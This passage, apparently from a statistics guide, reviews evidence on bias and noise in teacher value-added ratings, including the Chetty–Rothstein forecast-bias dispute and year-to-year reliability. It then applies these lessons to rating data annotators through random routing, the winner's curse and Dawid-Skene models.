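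Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013), in *Have We Identified Effective Teachers?*, repeated the test on a larger scale as part of the Gates-funded Measures of Effective Teaching project. In 2009–10 the project collected students' test gains, scored videos of lessons and surveyed students, and the researchers combined these measures into one prediction for each teacher. In 2010–11 they randomly assigned classes to 1,181 maths and English teachers in grades four to eight, in six districts that included New York, Dallas and Memphis. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports a coefficient of 0.96 on state tests in its summary, *Identifying Effective Teachers in the United States*. This result is for the combined prediction, not value added alone, although value added carried the most weight wherever it was available.

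The most recent of the three experiments, *An Evaluation of Bias in Three Measures of Teacher Quality* (Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues, 2017), was much smaller. It randomly assigned classes to 66 fourth- and fifth-grade maths teachers in four east coast districts. It also used a combined prediction, and found a coefficient of 0.847 with a standard error of 0.228. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.40 to 1.29, so the result is consistent with both no forecast bias and a forecast bias of 60 percent.

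They then pooled their result with the maths results of the two earlier experiments and got a coefficient of 0.946, with an interval from roughly 0.75 to 1.14. A forecast bias much above 25 percent is therefore unlikely, but the experiments can't distinguish a bias of 5 percent from one of 15 percent, and most of the later argument was about figures in that range.

### Students who moved and teachers who never joined

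The lottery matched teachers to class lists, but not all students stayed with their assigned teacher. In Los Angeles, 85 percent of students still had that teacher at the end of the year, and in the 66-teacher experiment 71 percent did. In the Measures of Effective Teaching project, the share ranged from 66 percent in Dallas to 27 percent in Memphis. The project held its lottery in the summer, before schools knew which students and teachers would turn up. Some students then changed class or school, and some teachers left or took different courses. A few schools ignored the lottery, which the researchers could tell because one teacher's whole list ended up in another teacher's room.

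The researchers kept every student in the group that the lottery had chosen and corrected for the moves afterwards. Dropping the students who moved would have reintroduced sorting, because families who get a child moved are probably not typical. According to J-PAL, students whose assigned teacher was rated one unit higher ended up with an actual teacher rated only 0.293 units higher, on average. If assignment to such a teacher raised scores by 0.28 units, the effect of actually having a teacher rated one unit higher would be 0.28/0.293, or about 0.96. This correction assumes that assignment affects students only by changing which teacher they actually have. It also multiplies any error in the 0.28 by about 3.4.

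Taking part was voluntary. In Los Angeles, the principals of another 19 pairs withdrew on the day of the swap. The lottery had swapped 10 of those pairs and left 9 alone, so the principals don't seem to have withdrawn because they disliked the outcome. Of the 316 teachers who joined Bacher-Hicks and colleagues' project at some point, only 132 were still teaching in participating schools by the third year. Of those, 78 were willing to continue and had principals who agreed, and 66 of them met the remaining conditions.

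A more serious limit is that principals had to consider every teacher in a group able to teach any of the group's classes. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues note that this generally ruled out specialists, such as special education teachers, and warn against applying the results to these teachers. But sorting is most likely to distort the rating of a teacher who gets the struggling readers every year.

Both of the later experiments found that schools had clearly sorted students among teachers in the years before random assignment. In the Measures of Effective Teaching schools, some teachers had consistently received the highest- or lowest-scoring students. If schools willing to accept a lottery had already been assigning students more or less at random, there would have been no sorting to bias the old ratings, and the test would have shown little.

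None of the three experiments moved teachers between schools, so they can't show whether a rating of +0.1 at one school means the same as +0.1 at another, although districts treat the two as equal. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues found only one study that had randomly assigned teachers across schools, by Glazerman and Protik in 2014. It detected no bias in elementary teachers' ratings, but its middle-school estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

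### When one teacher replaces another

Experiments on this scale are expensive and still leave wide margins of error. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) used ordinary staff turnover instead. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes of equal size, and one teacher is replaced by another whose rating is 0.3 higher. If the ratings are right, the grade's average score should rise by 0.3/3, or 0.1. If it typically rises by only 0.08 in such cases, the improvement is a fifth smaller than predicted, and the forecast bias is 20 percent.

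The design compares whole grades because principals sort students into classrooms within a grade. A principal might give the newcomer the strongest fourth graders, but this doesn't change who is in the grade.

To compare a grade's scores in 1994 and 1995, the analyst has to calculate the teachers' ratings from other years. Otherwise, if the 1995 class happened to do unusually well on the test, its scores would raise both the grade's average and its teachers' ratings. The ratings would then seem to predict a result that had been used to calculate them. Chetty and colleagues therefore left out both years.

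Their records covered about 2.5 million children between 1989 and 2009, in a district later identified as New York City. They had many staff changes to study, because in a typical year about 30 percent of teachers moved to another grade in the same school and another 12 percent changed schools or left the district. The coefficient was 0.974, with a standard error of 0.033, so the estimated forecast bias was 2.6 percent and the top of the confidence interval was 9.1 percent. When the estimates did not adjust for earlier scores, forecast bias exceeded 40 percent, which fits the experimental result for raw scores in Los Angeles.

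The staff-change test is far more precise than the experiments, but it needs an assumption that a lottery makes unnecessary. Incoming students must be equally strong, on average, in grades where teachers' ratings rise and grades where they fall. Chetty and colleagues argue that few families would move house because a single teacher had left. Using parents' tax records, they also found that family income and similar traits did not change in step with teachers' ratings. In middle schools, where maths and English have separate teachers, better-rated maths staff did not detectably raise English scores.

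In *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger applied the same method to a second large district and also found unbiased forecasts, with a coefficient of 1.03.

### The dispute over earlier scores

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced the New York result with North Carolina data, where the coefficient was 1.030. He also found that when the average rating of a grade's teachers rose by 0.1, the incoming students' scores from the year before were typically about 0.014 higher, although the new teachers could not have affected those scores. The New York and Los Angeles researchers confirmed the pattern in their own data.

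Rothstein concluded that higher-rated teachers tended to arrive at the same time as better-prepared students. This would make the ratings look more accurate than they were, because part of the rise in scores would have happened anyway. Adjusting for students' earlier scores lowered the North Carolina coefficient from 1.030 to 0.933.

In their 2017 reply, also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff objected that earlier scores can't be used to test a rating that is itself based on earlier scores. The following example is theirs, with numbers added. A fifth-grade teacher leaves after 1994, and a newcomer takes over in 1995. In 1993 the school's maths lessons happen to match the state test closely, which raises every grade's scores by 0.1 for that year only. The two groups of fifth graders are equally able.

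The 1994 fifth graders took their fourth-grade test in 1993, the lucky year, so their earlier scores are 0.1 too high. The 1995 group took it a year later and got no boost. The departing teacher's rating is based on the five years from 1989 to 1993, so the lucky year makes it 0.1/5, or 0.02, too high before shrinkage. The newcomer wasn't at the school in 1993, so the newcomer's rating has no such error. The teachers' average rating and the students' earlier scores therefore both fall between 1994 and 1995, and Rothstein's test finds a link between them. Yet the students have not changed, and the fifth-grade scores from 1994 and 1995 are a fair comparison.

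Leaving out 1994 and 1995 doesn't help, because the shared luck comes from 1993. Leaving out 1993 as well would remove it. But if good luck tends to last, because the school keeps the same well-matched textbook for several years, some of it will still affect the remaining years. Chetty and colleagues showed with simulated data that the prior-score test can fail for this reason even when the staff-change design is valid.

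The same scores can end up on both sides in a second way. Some teachers move up a grade with their students, so the students' earlier scores partly reflect those teachers' work. In one version of the New York test, dropping teachers who had taught the same students the year before cut the suspicious coefficient from 0.171 to 0.052, which was no longer statistically significant. The estimate of forecast bias did not change significantly.

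Rothstein responded with a version of the test that used no scores. He predicted students' results from traits such as race, sex and eligibility for free lunches, which aren't affected by luck on one year's tests. The predicted results still rose slightly when teachers' ratings rose (coefficient 0.035, standard error 0.009). This is good evidence that shared scores don't fully explain the North Carolina results. Chetty and colleagues found no such pattern with parents' traits in New York.

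Rothstein traced much of the problem to unrated teachers. A teacher who worked in the district for only one or two years has no rating if the analyst leaves those years out. Ratings were missing for 16 percent of the teacher observations in New York, 27 percent in North Carolina and 8 percent in Los Angeles. The main New York analysis dropped unrated teachers along with their students, so it no longer compared whole grades. In an extreme case, if only one of five classrooms had a rated teacher, the analysis would compare two single classrooms, and the principal's choice of students for them would matter again.

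When Rothstein put all the classrooms back and gave each unrated teacher the average rating of zero, the coefficient on students' traits fell to 0.001. The main coefficient also fell, to 0.904, or to 0.860 with an adjustment for earlier scores.

Chetty and colleagues argue that filling in zeros for missing ratings creates bias, because teachers at the same school tend to resemble one another. Suppose a teacher with a true effect of −0.3 leaves a grade with three classes, and the replacement has no rating. If the missing rating is filled in as zero, the predicted rise in the grade's average is 0.1. But the correlation between departing and arriving teachers in New York was about 0.2, so the replacement's expected effect is −0.06 and the expected rise is 0.24/3, or 0.08. The coefficient would therefore be 0.8 even if every actual rating were perfect.

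In one of their simulations, a fifth of teachers were unrated, and the coefficient was about 0.93 when it should have been 1. Rothstein thinks a correlation of 0.2 or less is too small to cause serious problems. But if the simulation is a fair guide to North Carolina, filling in zeros could account for about half of the gap between 0.860 and 1.

Both sides also looked at grades where every teacher had a rating, so there was nothing to drop or fill in. The coefficients were 0.990 in New York, 1.081 in North Carolina and 0.973 in Los Angeles. Rothstein called these estimates imprecise and pointed out that they came from a version of the analysis with weaker controls, but their standard errors, between 0.043 and 0.048, are small enough to make them informative. The estimates make it harder to argue that a large bias went undetected because some teachers had no rating, but they don't settle whether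 the analysis should adjust for earlier scores.

The reply compares three estimates of how much of a difference in ratings reflects teachers' causal effects:

| Estimate | Data | Unrated teachers | Adjusts for earlier scores | Causal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chetty and colleagues | New York | Left out | No | 95.7% |
| Rothstein | North Carolina | Left out | Yes | 93.3% |
| Rothstein | North Carolina | Given the average rating | Yes | 86.0% |

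The first figure comes from a stricter version of the New York analysis that compares grades and subjects within the same school and year. Rothstein's preferred estimate is about 85 percent.

Chetty and Rothstein testified on opposite sides of *Vergara v. California*, a lawsuit against the state's job protections for teachers. Rothstein had also been a referee for the original New York papers. Chetty's and Rothstein's numbers are closer together than the tone of their exchange suggests. Chetty and colleagues say using the ratings would have much the same average benefit for students whichever of the three figures is right. Rothstein worries mainly about what even a modest bias would do to individual teachers.

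### Right on average and wrong about individuals

Forecast bias concerns groups, while individual-level bias is the gap between one person's expected rating and their true effect. Individual-level bias can remain when forecast bias is zero, even with unlimited data. The invented example below assumes that chance has averaged out.

| Teacher | Rating | True effect | Individual-level bias |
|---|---|---|---|
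| P | +2 | +4 | −2 |
| Q | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| R | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| S | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| T | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| U | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| V | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| W | −2 | −4 | +2 |

The four teachers rated +2 have an average true effect of +2, and the four rated −2 have an average true effect of −2. The predicted and actual gaps between the groups are both 4 points, so forecast bias is zero. But all eight individual ratings are wrong, and S and T, who are equally good teachers, have ratings 4 points apart.

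The two kinds of bias are related by a formula. If $\theta$ is a teacher's true effect and $b$ is the individual-level bias, then

$$\lambda = \frac{V(\theta) + C(\theta,b)}{V(\theta) + V(b) + 2\,C(\theta,b)}$$

where $V$ is a variance and $C$ is a covariance, which is negative when better teachers tend to have ratings that are too low. If bias has nothing to do with how good the teacher is, the covariance is zero and $\lambda = 1/(1+V(b)/V(\theta))$. A coefficient of 0.957 then means that the variance of the bias is about 4.5 percent of the variance of true effects. That sounds tiny, but in standard deviations, which are on the same scale as the ratings, the bias is about 21 percent as large as the true effects. At Rothstein's preferred 0.85, it is about 42 percent as large.

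The covariance may not be zero. In the table, the best teachers have ratings that are too low and the worst have ratings that are too high, which exactly cancels the forecast bias. Chetty and colleagues consider exact cancellation an unlikely coincidence. Partial cancellation is more plausible, and Rothstein cites an estimate by Horvath that the correlation between bias and true effects in North Carolina is −0.3. With that correlation, forecast bias could be zero even if the standard deviation of the bias were 30 percent of the standard deviation of true effects. At a coefficient of 0.85, Rothstein puts the variance of the bias at nearly 35 percent of the variance of true effects.

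Forecast bias is the more important of the two when choosing a workforce. A district that hires or keeps higher-rated teachers wants to know how much its students will gain in total, and a forecast bias of 10 percent reduces the expected gain by 10 percent. In the table, replacing the −2 group with more teachers like the +2 group would raise the average across all eight classes by 2 points, as the ratings predict.

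Individual-level bias matters more when deciding whether to dismiss one person. If T is rated too low, rating W too high by the same amount doesn't correct T's rating. Rothstein estimates that even without the negative correlation, bias of the size he found would misclassify about 25 percent of teachers in evaluations. Chetty and colleagues accept that their design doesn't measure individual-level bias, and say that researchers should estimate it directly with new experiments. That is difficult in a school because an elementary teacher gets only one class a year.

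### Routing annotation items at random

An annotation manager can run such an experiment much more easily, because one annotator may label hundreds of items in a week. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomised items among annotators to check ratings earned under ordinary routing, so the examples here are illustrations with invented numbers.

Suppose a manager normally matches items to annotators by judgement, but assigns a random 10 percent of items to annotators at random. The manager rates each annotator on the ordinary items, adjusting for topic, and compares those ratings with accuracy on the random items, all of which an expert checks. Both columns below are in percentage points above or below the average annotator.

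| Annotator | Rating from ordinary items | Accuracy on random items |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +6 | +3 |
| Ben | +2 | +3 |
| Cara | −2 | −1 |
| Dev | −6 | −5 |

The best-fitting coefficient is 0.7, so about 30 percent of a predicted gap does not appear. If each annotator has done 1,600 random items at around 80 percent accuracy, the standard error of each figure in the last column is about one point. Ana's rating is three points too high, which is probably not just luck, and perhaps she usually gets easy items. The other three differ from their ratings by only a point each. Unlike the school studies, this check measures bias for each person as well as for the group. With only 100 random items each, the standard error would be four points, and luck could easily explain a gap like Ana's.

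The random items must not count towards the ratings they test. Otherwise, a lucky run on them would raise both an annotator's rating and the result used to check it, just as a lucky class in 1995 would raise both a teacher's rating and the grade's average. A similar problem arises if the manager grades annotators against the majority answer. When three people label each item, each annotator supplies a third of the votes that decide whether they were right. Grading each annotator against the other two, or against an expert, avoids this.

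Annotators may skip items or pass them on, just as students left their assigned classes. If Ana can decline random items that look difficult, the ones she keeps are no longer a random sample. The manager should record who first received each item and compare annotators on that basis, even if the item was later skipped or passed on. If many items change hands, the manager can use this record to correct for the moves, as the school researchers did.

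Overlapping assignments are another option when random routing would be disruptive. If Ana gets 85 percent of a batch right and Ben gets 80 percent of the same batch, the difficulty of the items can't explain the gap. Ben and Cara might then score 90 and 92 percent on an easier batch. Ana is 5 points ahead of Ben and Cara is 2 points ahead of him, which suggests that Ana is 3 points ahead of Cara, although they never saw the same items. This calculation assumes that the gaps between people are the same on easy and hard batches, which random routing doesn't require. If two projects share neither items nor annotators, the manager can't link their scores this way and is in the same position as a district comparing teachers at different schools.

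A manager can copy the staff-change design when annotators move between projects. Suppose three people each label a third of a project's items. One leaves, and the replacement has a rating 6 points higher, based on work elsewhere. The project's accuracy should rise by 2 points. If accuracy typically rises by only 1.5 points after such changes, forecast bias is 25 percent. The manager should use ratings from other projects and other weeks, and check that the new items are no easier than the old ones. Projects often change their instructions and their staff at the same time, which would spoil the comparison. New recruits with no rating pose the same problem as New York's short-term teachers. Giving them all the average rating could mislead if a project tends to hire people similar to those who left.

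Random routing is a bad idea where items need specialists. Sending X-rays to people who can't read them would produce useless labels. The manager can still randomise among the radiologists, but the results will compare radiologists only with one another. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues similarly placed about 7 percent of students by hand and left them out of the analysis, in some cases because a student needed a particular teacher, such as the only one certified to teach children who were still learning English.

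Specialisation also makes it unclear what a single rating should measure. *Teacher Effectiveness and Classroom Composition* (Aucejo, Coate and colleagues, 2018) analysed 147 elementary maths teachers from the Measures of Effective Teaching project and found that their effectiveness depended on whom they taught. For instance, challenging, discussion-based teaching worked less well in classes where students' earlier scores varied widely. In simulations, moving teachers between classes in the same school changed their rankings substantially.

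An annotator could likewise be 10 points better than average on legal documents and 2 points worse on everything else. If a tenth of the random items are legal, that annotator's overall result relative to the average will be 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 points. This is an unbiased estimate of the annotator's performance on a typical item, but a manager who relied on it might drop the best person for the legal work. Reporting results separately for each type of item would prevent this if each type had enough random items.

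## Repeated measurement: how far ratings move by chance

Even when random assignment removes sorting, luck still affects ratings. Rating the same people again helps separate luck from skill, because a lasting difference between people should show up a second time and luck usually won't.

### How well one year predicts the next

McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues (2009), in *The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates*, rated maths teachers in five large Florida school districts every year from 2000–01 to 2004–05. They left out teachers with fewer than 15 tested students in a year, whose ratings were too noisy to use. In the published version, from the same year, the correlation between a teacher's ratings in consecutive years ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and from 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. Dan Goldhaber and Michael Hansen found similar correlations for elementary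 teachers in North Carolina, about 0.5 in maths and 0.3 in reading.

With correlations this low, many teachers change rank. If ratings were pure luck, 20 percent of the teachers in the top fifth would be there again the next year. In Florida about a third were, and roughly one in ten fell to the bottom fifth. Of the teachers who started in the bottom fifth, about a third stayed there and one in ten rose to the top fifth. Dale Ballou found that 30 percent of the maths teachers in the bottom quarter of a Tennessee district were in the top half a year later.

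The choice of model also affects how much ratings move. In San Diego, Koedel and Betts found that 30 percent of teachers in the lowest fifth stayed there when the model gave every student and school a separate baseline, compared with 43 percent when it did not. Estimating thousands of baselines takes up much of the information in the scores that could otherwise be used to rate teachers.

### Luck, disturbances and real change

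A teacher's result for one year is again roughly $u_j + v_{jt} + \bar e_{jt}$: a lasting effect, a one-year disturbance to the class or the teacher, and the students' average luck. Reliability is the lasting part's share of the variance:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V(u)}{V(u)+V(v)+V(\bar e)}$$

McCaffrey and colleagues call this share "stability" and use "reliability" for a ratio that counts $v_{jt}$ as part of the signal. If only $u_j$ carries over from year to year, the correlation between two years' ratings estimates stability.

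They calculated $V(\bar e)$ from the standard errors of the ratings and found that students' individual luck made up 30 to 60 percent of the variance. The lasting part made up about half of the remainder for elementary teachers and 70 percent for middle-school teachers.

Averaging over $k$ years divides both $V(v)$ and $V(\bar e)$ by $k$. The table shows the average results for Florida, with the one-year figures calculated from the two-year ones.

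| Years averaged | Reliability, elementary | Reliability, middle school |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Adding a second year of data helps most. Even with three years, almost half of the variance in elementary teachers' ratings does not reflect lasting differences between them. Averaging over many years also hides real changes, so the rating of a teacher who has improved a lot will still reflect the early years.

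The causes of $v_{jt}$ are harder to identify. They could include a disruptive student, a class that gets on well, a test that happens to match what the teacher emphasised, or a teacher who really did teach better that year. McCaffrey and colleagues lean towards real changes in teaching. But experience, advanced degrees and recent training explained less than 1 percent of the variance in $v_{jt}$ for elementary teachers and 2 to 7 percent for middle-school teachers. Bitler and colleagues also found one-year disturbances in children's height, which better teaching can't explain.

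The difference between elementary and middle schools also suggests that class disturbances matter. A middle-school teacher usually has several classes a year, so one odd class counts for less, whereas a real change in the teacher would affect every class. Comparing a teacher's classes within the same year would more directly separate class disturbances from changes in the teacher.

High reliability doesn't prove that a rating is accurate. Raw average scores would be very stable if the same teachers always got the strongest students. In Florida, the model that controlled for last year's score gave more stable ratings than the simple gains model in every district, although luck affected both about equally. The more stable ratings may also have been more biased. McCaffrey and colleagues suspect that they were more stable because some teachers got better-prepared classes every year, in ways that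 one earlier score didn't capture.

### Acting on a noisy rating

In *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang estimated how often a school system would misjudge upper-elementary teachers. A system that compares a teacher with the average would be wrong about 35 percent of the time with one year of data and 25 percent with three. Across all teachers, including those whose true effects are far from the cutoff and so easy to classify, the rates of wrongly flagging and wrongly missing teachers are each about 20 percent with one year and 10 percent with three.

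Critics often cite such figures as a reason not to use value added in decisions about jobs. Staiger and Kane (2013), in *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures*, reply that the correlation between two years understates what one year reveals. Next year's rating is noisy too, and a principal deciding whether to keep a teacher cares about the teacher's lasting effect. If luck in one year is unrelated to luck in another, and $r$ is the correlation between two years' ratings, then

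$$\text{corr}(\text{one year's rating},\, u) = \frac{V(u)}{\sqrt{V(u)}\,\sqrt{V(u)/r}} = \sqrt{r}$$

A year-to-year correlation of 0.36 therefore means a correlation of 0.6 with the teacher's lasting effect.

They checked this in three large districts, using teachers with at least six years of ratings. In maths in the first district, the year-to-year correlation was 0.42, which implies a correlation of 0.65 with the lasting effect. The correlation between one year's rating and the teacher's career average was also 0.65.

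The match is less reassuring than it looks because the career average appears to include the year being tested, so that year's luck affects both sides of the comparison. For teachers whose effectiveness never changed, this overlap would raise the correlation to about 0.71. The actual correlation is lower than this kind of calculation predicts in both subjects in all three districts. One likely reason is that teachers' effectiveness changes gradually, so ratings several years apart are less alike than ratings from consecutive years.

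Still, one bad year was informative. Of teachers in the bottom tenth for one year, 61 to 81 percent were in the bottom quarter over their careers and 5 to 17 percent were above average, depending on the district and subject.

Staiger and Kane argue that a principal should compare a teacher with the likely replacement. Students of teachers rated in the bottom quarter after one year could be expected to score about 0.10 standard deviations below average in future. A novice's students typically score 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations below average in the first year, and the novice catches up within two or three years. Replacing a bottom-quarter teacher with a novice could therefore be expected to raise scores slightly in the first year and clearly after that.

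A significance test would usually lead to the opposite decision. Most teachers near the tenth percentile did worse over their careers than the average novice, but their one-year ratings were not significantly different from average. The test protects against wrongly dismissing a good teacher and gives much less weight to the harm that keeping a poor one does to students.

The same reasoning favours value added over seniority. In one district, teachers rated in the top quarter for maths in their first year outperformed those rated in the bottom quarter by 0.28 standard deviations in their third and fourth years. The gap was smaller in reading and in the other district with enough data. Seniority can identify beginners, but their average disadvantage is much smaller than 0.28 and soon disappears. The usual alternative to both was a brief classroom visit, and the Center for American Progress'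 *When the Stakes Are High, Can We Rely on Value-Added?* notes that such evaluations typically rated fewer than 1 percent of teachers unsatisfactory.

The benefits are small, however. If a district could see teachers' true effects and kept only the top 60 percent, McCaffrey and colleagues estimate that the average teacher would improve by about 0.04 standard deviations. Selecting on one year of ratings instead would lose 47 percent of that gain in elementary schools, leaving about 0.02. Staiger and Kane's figures imply that replacing the whole bottom quarter with average teachers would raise the overall average by a quarter of 0.10, or 0.025. Neither estimate allows for good candidates avoiding a job that they could lose after one unlucky year. Koedel and colleagues note that Rothstein has raised this effect on the supply of teachers.

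Whether one year of data is enough therefore depends on who is harmed by a mistake. Using one year of data improves the odds for the next class, but it does not help a dismissed teacher who would have been above average.

### A different test, a different ranking

Even without luck, a teacher's rank can depend on the test. Suppose one teacher adds 6 points in fractions and 2 in geometry, while another adds 3 and 5. The first teacher leads 5 points to 3.5 if three-quarters of the questions are on fractions and the rest are on geometry, but trails 3 to 4.5 if those proportions are reversed.

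Bruhn, Gilraine and colleagues (2025), in *Do Test Scores Misrepresent Test Results?*, found evidence of such differences in Texas, using 1.31 billion answers from almost 5 million students to individual test questions. They ranked teachers by value added on the whole test and on each question. If the test measured a single ability, the rankings would agree except for noise. The average correlation was 0.66, and noise in the answers to single questions didn't fully explain why it was below 1.

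They also used the answers to predict which teachers would be in the bottom 5 percent for their effects on students' later outcomes. Ratings based on total scores disagreed with these predictions 44.9 percent of the time for high school graduation and 39.6 percent for college attendance. The best question weights also differed between the two outcomes, so a school system has to decide what it wants teachers to achieve before it can identify the worst ones.

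Florida gave its students two maths tests, one that counted towards school grades and one that didn't. McCaffrey and colleagues found that individual luck made up about 30 percent of the variance in teacher ratings on the first test and 43 percent on the second, for the same students and models. However, the year-to-year correlation in ratings was higher on the first test in some districts and on the second in others.

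An annotation manager faces the same problem when choosing golden questions. If most of them are obvious spam, the ratings will favour people who spot spam well, even if the project mainly needs people who can recognise sarcasm. Adding more spam questions will make the ratings more reliable but no more relevant to the project.

### Checking annotators on 100 items or 900

The formula is simpler for an annotator whose items all come from the same steady stream, because there are no class disturbances. Suppose annotators' true accuracy averages 90 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If an expert checks $n$ randomly chosen items from each person, chance adds a standard deviation of about

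$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n}}\ \text{points}$$

With 100 items the chance error is 3 points, so reliability is $3^2/(3^2+3^2)$, or 0.5. With 900 items the error is 1 point, and reliability is $3^2/(3^2+1^2)$, or 0.9. To cut the error to a third, the manager has to check nine times as many items.

Now suppose the manager has 1,000 annotators and drops the 100 with the lowest scores. If both true accuracy and luck follow bell curves, the results are roughly these:

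| | 100 checked items each | 900 checked items each |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dropped, and truly among the 100 least accurate | 47 | 78 |
| Dropped, but truly above average | 5 | 0 |
| True average accuracy of those dropped | 86.3% | 85.0% |

With 100 items each, more than half of the people dropped are not among the 100 least accurate. But many of them are only slightly more accurate than that group, so the rule still helps the team somewhat. If the manager replaces everyone dropped with annotators of average ability, the team's accuracy rises by 0.37 points. It would rise by 0.50 with 900 items each, and by 0.53 with perfect knowledge of each annotator's accuracy.

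The rule is worse when some people have far fewer checked items than others. An average annotator with only 25 checked items has about a 16 percent chance of scoring below 84 percent by bad luck. With 900 items, the chance is practically zero. A ranking of raw scores therefore puts too many newcomers, who have few checked items, at the top and the bottom. McCaffrey and colleagues warn of the same problem for teachers with few tested students.

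A manager can collect more evidence in a few days, whereas a principal has to wait a year. After checking 100 items for each person, the manager could check another 800 for each of the 300 lowest scorers. Those 300 would include about 83 of the 100 truly least accurate people. This would take 340,000 checks, compared with 900,000 to check 900 items for everyone.

### The winner's curse

Luck lifts some people into the top tenth, just as it pushes others into the bottom tenth. With 100 checked items each, the top tenth of these annotators would score about 97.4 percent on average, but their true accuracy would average only 93.7. Their scores would drop by almost four points on a fresh set of items, even if no one had got worse. This is known as the winner's curse. A manager who gives this group a bonus and then sees their scores fall could wrongly conclude that the bonus made them careless.

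Shrinkage corrects the expected scores, but it can't identify who was lucky. Luck also becomes a bigger problem as the number of comparisons grows. *Welfare Added?* (Eastmond, Ricks and colleagues, 2026) studies how a district should assign teachers when each teacher may be better with some students than others. Dividing students into more types allows closer matching but leaves fewer students per estimate, so the teacher who looks best for a given type is more likely to have just been lucky.

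In practice, the best assignments used several outcomes, not just maths, but divided students only by their earlier achievement. After a correction for the winner's curse, they still raised students' average lifetime earnings by $3,000 in present value. Some detail was therefore useful, but the best assignments used much less than the data allowed.

A manager who wants the best annotator for each topic faces the same trade-off. Suppose ten annotators each have 900 checked items, split evenly across nine topics, and each annotator's true accuracy is the same on every topic. The annotator with the best overall score will have a true accuracy of about 94.4 percent on average. If the manager instead picks the top scorer in each topic, the winners will appear to be 96.5 percent accurate, but their true accuracy will average 93.3 percent. Splitting the scores by topic lowers true accuracy by about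 a point here, so it is worthwhile only if each annotator's accuracy varies enough between topics to make up for the loss.

### When the work keeps changing

Annotators produce far more data than teachers do, but their work also changes faster. A project may get new guidelines in March and a new topic in April. Checking more items, like having a bigger class, does not reduce the error caused by a disturbance that affects the whole batch, such as an ambiguous instruction or a tight deadline.

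In the example where annotators' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 points, suppose each batch also shifts an annotator's accuracy by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If all 900 checked items come from one batch, reliability is $9/(9+4+1)$, or 0.64, instead of 0.9. Even an unlimited number of items from that batch couldn't raise it above 0.69. Spreading the 900 items across nine batches raises reliability to 0.86 without adding checks, because the batch effects mostly cancel out.

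In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect. They used existing sets of human labels to simulate comparisons between two AI models, one of which they had deliberately made worse, and measured how many labels it took to detect the difference. In one set, annotators had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. Detecting a difference in accuracy took 500 labels when the simulation treated the labels on different comments as unrelated. It took 2,500 when the simulation kept the batches together, because each annotator's habits carried over from one comment to the next, so the labels contained less independent information than the same number of unrelated labels.

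That study compared items, not weeks or months. McCaffrey and colleagues reviewed changes over time in other jobs. The most relevant comparison is with textile workers paid by the piece, because their work is also repetitive and individual. The correlation between their output in one week and the next was about 0.9, but it fell to about 0.55 over longer periods. Ratings of salespeople, university faculty and baseball players had correlations of 0.2 to 0.7 over months or years, similar to those of teachers.

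If annotators resemble textile workers, their ratings could look very reliable from week to week and still poorly predict their work six months later. Managers can test this by comparing how strongly ratings correlate between adjacent months and between months further apart. If the correlation is much lower for months further apart, annotators' relative accuracy is drifting and old scores should count for less.

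New guidelines can suddenly make old scores less informative about annotators' current accuracy. Suppose that, across annotators, true accuracy under the old and new guidelines has a correlation of 0.7. A score on 900 old items then has a correlation of $0.7 \times \sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.66, with true accuracy under the new guidelines. A score on 100 new items has a slightly higher correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. Combining the two with suitable weights raises the correlation to about 0.80, so the manager should keep using the old scores alongside the new ones.

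Staiger and Kane's argument applies well to annotators, at least while the task stays the same. Suppose half the annotators have a relevant degree and are, on average, 1 point more accurate than the rest. Knowing whether someone has the degree would then be about as informative as checking three of their items. Even a noisy rating based on ten items would be a better guide, and one based on 100 would be far better. A credential would have to predict accuracy much more strongly to be as useful as these ratings, as it might for reading X-rays.

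Annotators, like teachers, should be compared with their likely replacements. An annotator who scores 85 percent on 100 items isn't statistically significantly below the average of 90, but the best estimate of their true accuracy is 87.5 percent. If trained recruits average 89 percent and vary as much as current annotators do, replacing this annotator would gain 1.5 points on average, though the recruit would have about a one in three chance of being less accurate. If checking another 100 items costs less than hiring and training someone, the manager should do that first, using items from more than one batch.

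## Statistical models of annotator checks

Checking more of an annotator's items reduces the effect of luck. It doesn't help if one annotator got harder items than another, or if nobody knows the right answers. Statisticians have worked on these problems since the 1970s by estimating annotators' skill and the correct labels together. Preference data is even harder to model, because many pairs of answers have no correct label to estimate.

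### Estimating skill and labels together

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to work out patients' true answers when several clinicians had recorded them differently. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, call the model a workhorse of crowdsourcing, the practice of having many people label data. It gives each annotator a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each answer for each true label:

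$$A_m(k,g) = P(\text{annotator } m \text{ answers } k \mid \text{the true label is } g)$$

Dawid and Skene estimated these probabilities iteratively. The analyst can start with majority votes as provisional labels and calculate how often each annotator departs from them. The analyst then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate, and uses the new labels to re-estimate the error rates, repeating both steps until the estimates barely change.

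A confusion matrix corrects for one kind of sorting, in which annotators receive different proportions of abusive and harmless posts. Suppose two annotators each recognise 70 percent of abusive posts and 95 percent of harmless ones, so their confusion matrices are the same. If half of the first annotator's posts are abusive but only a tenth of the second's are, the first will label 82.5 percent of posts correctly and the second 92.5 percent.

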